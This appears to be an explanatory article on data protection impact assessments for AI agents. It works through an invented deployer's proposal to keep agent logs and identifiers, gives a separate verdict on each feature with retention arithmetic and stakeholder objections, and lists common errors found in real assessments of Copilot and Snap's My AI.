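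European organisations already write documents of this kind. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a standard form for public consultation, the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). In it, an organisation explains why it needs each item of data, who receives it and how long it will be kept. The organisation also provides evidence that the plan works and is the least intrusive option, compares benefits and harms, and reports the views of the people affected. The invented assessment covers the same topics but gives a separate verdict on each feature, so that the deployer cannot use the good features to justify the bad ones.

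### What the proposal is for and what it would hold

The deployer states its purpose as "safety, quality and compliance". Almost any record would serve that purpose, so the assessor asks for a narrower one: to establish, when someone reports harm, what an agent did, who authorised it and which company's software was at fault. This covers the 400 incidents but not advertising or general searches of users' conversations, which would need their own assessment.

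An agent takes an average of 20 recorded actions a month for its user. Five years of logs would hold 1,200 entries per user, including the full text of instructions and of the files the agent opened. The permanent identifier would connect those entries to the records of every shop, clinic and bank involved. If an agent deals with 30 services in a year, 435 pairs of services could match their records of the same person.

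A lasting code has ordinary uses inside one service. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, the British government's chatbot uses a code to group signed-in users' conversations into a history, measure their use and track it through analytics. A history needs a lasting code, though no other organisation has to see it, but the deployer's identifier would leave the service with every request.

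### Ninety days or five years

| | Five years | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Records held | 60 months × 40 million = 2.4 billion | 3 months × 40 million = 120 million |
| Records per user | 1,200 | 60 |
| Incidents covered, out of 400 a year | Up to 400 | 380 |
| Records held per incident covered | 6 million | About 316,000 |

Ninety days of logs contain 5% of the records and cover 95% of the incidents. To cover the remaining 20 incidents, the deployer would have to keep another 2.28 billion records, or 114 million per incident.

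The deployer can reach 380 incidents a year only if it copies the relevant entries into a case file when a report arrives, so that a copy survives the deletion. Otherwise, an investigator who hears about a fraud on day 89 has one day to find the evidence. At 50 entries per incident, a year's case files would hold about 19,000 entries, a tiny addition to 120 million.

The figure of 400 includes only harm that somebody noticed. A shopper notices the wrong washing machine, but someone whose agent wrote a poor job application may never hear from the employer. The true number of slow harms could therefore be much higher than 20. That is a good reason to look for them, but a longer log will help only if someone searches it for bias.

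Published retention periods vary too much to show how long a service should keep its data. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), a ruling by Britain's privacy regulator on Snapchat's My AI chatbot, reports that the company keeps data about each query for 180 days but keeps most conversations until the user deletes them or closes the account. Microsoft keeps diagnostic data from its Copilot assistant for up to 18 months, a period that Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), written for Dutch schools and universities, called excessive. The invented deployer knows how soon people report incidents, which is better evidence than other companies' practices.

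### The 20 incidents that surface late

Suppose 12 of the 20 concern job applications in which agents described some groups' qualifications less fully than others'. The other eight concern purchases with a hidden fault, such as travel insurance that excludes the user's illness.

An investigator has to compare applicants to detect bias, so one applicant's log is not enough. A small protected sample would make the comparison possible. If 200,000 of the monthly actions are job applications, the deployer could send 1% of them, or 2,000 a month, to an outside body that removes the names, keeps each application for two years and answers only questions about bias. That body would hold at most 48,000 applications at a time.

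Suppose agents leave out a relevant qualification in 8% of applications from a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, and in 5% of everyone else's. One month's sample would contain about 200 applications from the group and 1,800 from others. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,800) ≈ 0.020

or 2 percentage points. A gap of 3 points is only 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. A full year would supply 2,400 and 21,600 applications, and the same gap would exceed five standard errors.

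The sample would expose the career histories of up to 48,000 people, or 2.4% of users. To know which group each applicant belonged to, the outside body would also have to ask for sensitive facts such as ethnicity, and the people who agree to answer may not be typical. The sample would help few individuals, since any particular application would have only a 1 in 100 chance of being included. The deployer should first test its agents on invented applicants who differ only in name or age. This exposes nobody, although invented files may lack the unusual details that cause problems in real ones.

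Signed receipts would help individuals if the deployer also issued a signed copy of every application. Some users would lose their receipts, and a controlling partner might read them. If seven in ten people kept theirs, receipts would cover 14 of the 20 late incidents, and nobody could reconstruct the other six.

### The table of flows

The assessor describes each flow by the five parameters of contextual integrity and records a finding.

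| Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information type | Transmission principle | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Deployer | User and people they mention | Instructions | Needed for the task | Conforms |
| Calendar, inbox and other tools | Deployer | User and correspondents | Everything the tool returns | Fetched for the task | Breach where it exceeds the task |
| Deployer | Shop or clinic | User | Order or booking | Needed to supply the service | Conforms |
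| Deployer | Shop or clinic | User | Permanent identifier | Attached to every request | Breach |
| Deployer | Every service in the chain | User | All other steps in the task | Automatic | Breach |
| Deployer | Its own archive | User and people they mention | Full text | Kept for five years in case of need | Breach |
| Deployer | Fraud investigator | Suspected user | Account behind one order | A specific report and legal power | Conforms |

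The first two rows need as much attention as the messages to shops. Ngong and colleagues tested agents and found that most privacy violations arose when the user's instruction contained more information than the task required or when a tool returned too much. A deployer that keeps full logs stores the extra information in both cases.

### The affected people and their objections

The assessor interviews each group separately, without the deployer present, and asks about the proposal and about keeping less.

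| Group | Main objection to the proposal | Main objection to keeping less |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A new owner could read five years of their lives | They may lose evidence for a late claim |
| People mentioned in instructions | They never agreed and cannot correct mistakes | Few object |
| Job applicants | Strangers could read their career histories | Nobody would discover biased applications |
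| Clinic receptionists | The trace shows which other clinics a patient tried first | They may be unable to prove what the agent asked for |
| Fraud victims | Their details would spread to every service in a chain | Evidence may disappear before they notice the loss |
| Small shops | They would have to protect data they do not want | They could not recognise a customer whom other shops have banned |

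The receptionists' objection changes the design. The deployer had thought of a trace as technical data, but it can show a clinic that it was a patient's fourth choice, and therefore that three others were full or refused. In the survey, only 4% of users strongly oppose five-year logs, but 24% of the people mentioned in instructions do, so the logs are a value dam when the assessor counts each group separately.

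### A verdict on each feature

| Feature | Verdict | Reason | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of each action, with its time, service, price and approval | Accept | Investigators need it for almost every incident | None |
| Full text of instructions and files | Change | Instructions help settle disputes, but most of the files do not | Sealed instructions, and hashes of files |
| Storage for five years | Reject | Twenty incidents do not justify 2.28 billion more records | Ninety days, case files, receipts and the protected sample |
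| Permanent identifier for each user | Reject | Any two services could match a person's records | A different pseudonym for each service |
| Trace identifier for each task | Accept | It shows whose software made the mistake | None |
| Trace visible to every service | Change | Each service needs only its own step | An encrypted trace that an auditor can read after a complaint |

The deployer argues that a permanent identifier would help shops recognise dangerous agents. But Loosemore (2026) points out in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, that many agents work inside the user's own browser or app, so a shop may see what looks like an ordinary customer. A fraudster could switch to one of these agents.

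Loosemore also advises services to put limits on consequential actions, such as a spending cap, a new confirmation request, and a way to undo the result. These work even if the agent shows no identifier. They could also prevent some of the 400 incidents, whereas a log can only help explain them. The assessor therefore adds a cap and a confirmation step to the design, neither of which the deployer had proposed.

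### The revised design at work

Suppose an agent books a hotel through a travel agency. The agency and the hotel receive different pseudonyms, and each stores a trace code that it cannot read. The deployer records the time, the price and the approval, and seals the instruction. The user gets a signed receipt. If nobody complains, the deployer deletes its records after 90 days.

If the hotel reports a stolen card on day 60, the deployer copies the entries into a case file and finds the account behind the hotel's pseudonym. Two outside custodians can agree to unseal the instruction if the investigator shows why the other entries are not enough.

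The agent also keeps separate memories for health, work and shopping. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* summarises a regulator's warning that an agent serving several activities may drift from one purpose to another. Pseudonyms cannot prevent this drift, because it happens within one agent.

The approval depends on these conditions.

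1. After six months, investigators reopen 50 closed cases using only the action records. If they solve as many as before, the deployer stops storing instructions.
2. If people report fewer than 90% of incidents within 90 days, the assessor reconsiders the retention period.
3. An outside auditor checks a random selection of staff searches every month. If more than one in 20 lacks a valid report number, the deployer suspends searches until it has explained them.
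4. The sample of job applications ends after two years unless it has helped to find or rule out bias.
5. A new owner, a new kind of task or an order for records by topic triggers a new assessment.

The monthly check follows the Danish regulator's view that organisations should normally spot-check their logs to see whether staff open only what their work requires. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), an assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot by the Danish government agencies Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, cites this view.

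Each condition needs a consequence, because otherwise a review can leave a dispute unresolved. When Privacy Company rated Microsoft's 18-month data retention a medium risk in September 2025, the Dutch education cooperative SURF planned to reassess it after six months and warned that the rating could rise. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) gives Microsoft's account of the reassessment, in which the rating and the retention period were unchanged in May 2026. Microsoft maintained that it complied with the law because the data exclude customers' content and help keep the service secure.

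### Disputes the design leaves open

Six people a year will have a late complaint and no record to support it. The assessor judged this better than storing five years of records of everyone's lives, but any of the six could reasonably disagree.

People mentioned in instructions still have no say in whether the deployer holds their details, which it will do for up to 90 days. To ask their permission, the deployer would first have to identify and contact them, which would intrude on them further.

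Small shops are also worse off, because a user whom one shop has banned can appear at the next under a new pseudonym. Only the deployer can link the pseudonyms, so the shops have to trust it to act against its own paying customers.

### If the agents also trade securities

Suppose one recorded action in 100 is an order to buy or sell securities. The 90-day period was based on how quickly victims report harm, but victims of market manipulation may never know about it. One agent could place large orders to push up a price and cancel them before anyone accepts, while another agent sells for the same client through a different broker. Each broker would see fairly ordinary trading. A regulator can find the manipulation only by joining the two sets of records, and separate pseudonyms would prevent that.

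The law also differs. Article 25 of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation requires investment firms to keep order and transaction data, including the client's identity, for five years. The assessor therefore accepts five-year retention and a lasting client identifier for these orders, but only brokers and the regulator may see the identifier.

The earlier verdict still applies to the other 99% of actions. Five years of orders come to 24 million records, and 90 days of everything else comes to about 119 million. The total of 143 million is 6% of what the deployer first proposed. If the deployer argued that financial rules justified five years of grocery orders, the assessor would reject that argument.

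### If officials seek out journalists' sources

Suppose the service operates in a country where officials try to identify journalists' sources. A ministry employee tells an agent to fill in a newspaper's contact form and later to book a train to the reporter's town. Officials order the deployer to list every account whose agent opened the newspaper's site in the past 90 days.

The list has 3,000 accounts. Comparing it with the ministry's staff list leaves 12, and the train booking leaves one. The officials needed only the action records, which the assessor accepted in the original case, and not the text of any instruction. The pseudonyms do not help because the deployer can reverse them, and custodians under the same government may have to cooperate.

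Deleting only the visits to newspapers would not be safe either, because an unexplained gap just before a train booking could draw attention. Keeping everyone's records for less time is better. A seven-day log would hold about 9.3 million entries. If people report 60% of incidents within a week, the log would cover 240 of the 400. Receipts might cover 112 of the other 160, for a total of 352. The original revised design covers 394, so protecting sources would leave at least 42 more incidents a year without evidence.

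The drawbacks could be greater, because receipts also become dangerous. Officials who seize the employee's phone could find the train booking there, so users must be able to refuse or delete receipts. If officials can also order the deployer to start recording everyone who contacts a newspaper, keeping records for even seven days is too long. The deployer should then run the agent on the user's own device without central records, or not offer the service in that country.

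| Feature | Original case | Securities orders | Officials seek sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action records | 90 days | Five years | Seven days or none |
| Text of instructions | Sealed for 90 days | Sealed for five years if it led to an order | Not stored |
| Identifier | Different for each service | Lasting, for brokers and the regulator | Different for each task |
| Trace | An auditor can read it after a complaint | The regulator can read it | None |
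| Receipts | Automatic | Automatic | Only if the user asks |

### Common errors and how to spot them

An assessment may omit the retention period or take it from an unrelated policy. The ICO provisionally found that Snap's first four assessments of My AI did not clearly state how long the company kept each kind of data, and considered it impossible to assess the risks without that information. NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) for Microsoft's Copilot Chat gives a period of 180 days but explains it only as part of the retention policy for Microsoft Teams, a separate messaging program. A reader should look for a reason connected to the purpose of keeping the data, such as how long people take to report harm. Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It leave the period to each authority that uses their assessment, so a reader also needs that authority's supplement.

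Assessments often claim necessity without discussing alternatives. NHS England takes one sentence to answer whether it needs all the data, and that sentence refers to another assessment and to local needs. Boardman, in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, notes that the regulator valued evidence of measures Snap had considered but not adopted. If an assessment of keeping logs for five years never mentions keeping them for 90 days, the assessor probably compared five years only with keeping no logs.

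Many assessors consult only colleagues. NHS England lists the people it consulted, who are programme, security, privacy and legal staff at the health service and its contractor Accenture. The Danish agencies Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It decided not to consult the people affected, partly because they included nearly all the country's citizens. Although the agencies could not have asked everyone, they could easily have found a sample. A reader can check whether any feature changed because of what an outsider said.

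A safeguard may not address the risk it is listed beside. Encryption, for instance, protects a log from thieves but does nothing when the service is designed to send a shop too much data. Boardman reports that some of Snap's early safeguards were inaccurate or irrelevant, and says templates and ready-made lists make this mistake hard to avoid. The reader can ask which row in the table of flows would change if the deployer removed the safeguard, which serves no purpose if every row would stay the same.

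Scores such as "probable", "significant" and "high" can hide a lack of reasoning. The first four versions of Snap's assessment recorded a high remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17. Snap later said this was a mistake, and the ICO accepted the explanation. The error could have lasted through four versions only if nobody was using the score to make a decision. A reader should look for what the organisation did differently because it rated a risk as high.

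An answer of "Not applicable" is worth checking against the rest of the document. NHS England gives that answer to the question about sharing personal data with other organisations, but says in its description of the system that Copilot Chat sends search queries to Bing, where Microsoft sets its own rules for the data. The queries don't include usernames, which may explain the answer, but a user could still type a patient's name.

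Some assessors examine only what an agent finally sends, so they miss the violations that Ngong and colleagues found earlier in the task. Their assessments have rows for the shop and the clinic but none for what the agent read while doing the task.

Readers can also mistake a complete assessment for evidence that the practice it describes is acceptable. The ICO approved Snap's fifth assessment in part because it stated the retention periods, but expressly did not decide whether those periods were lawful. The dates also matter, since Snap finished its first version three days before releasing My AI to paying subscribers, and the approved version came seven months after the chatbot reached all of Snap's British users.
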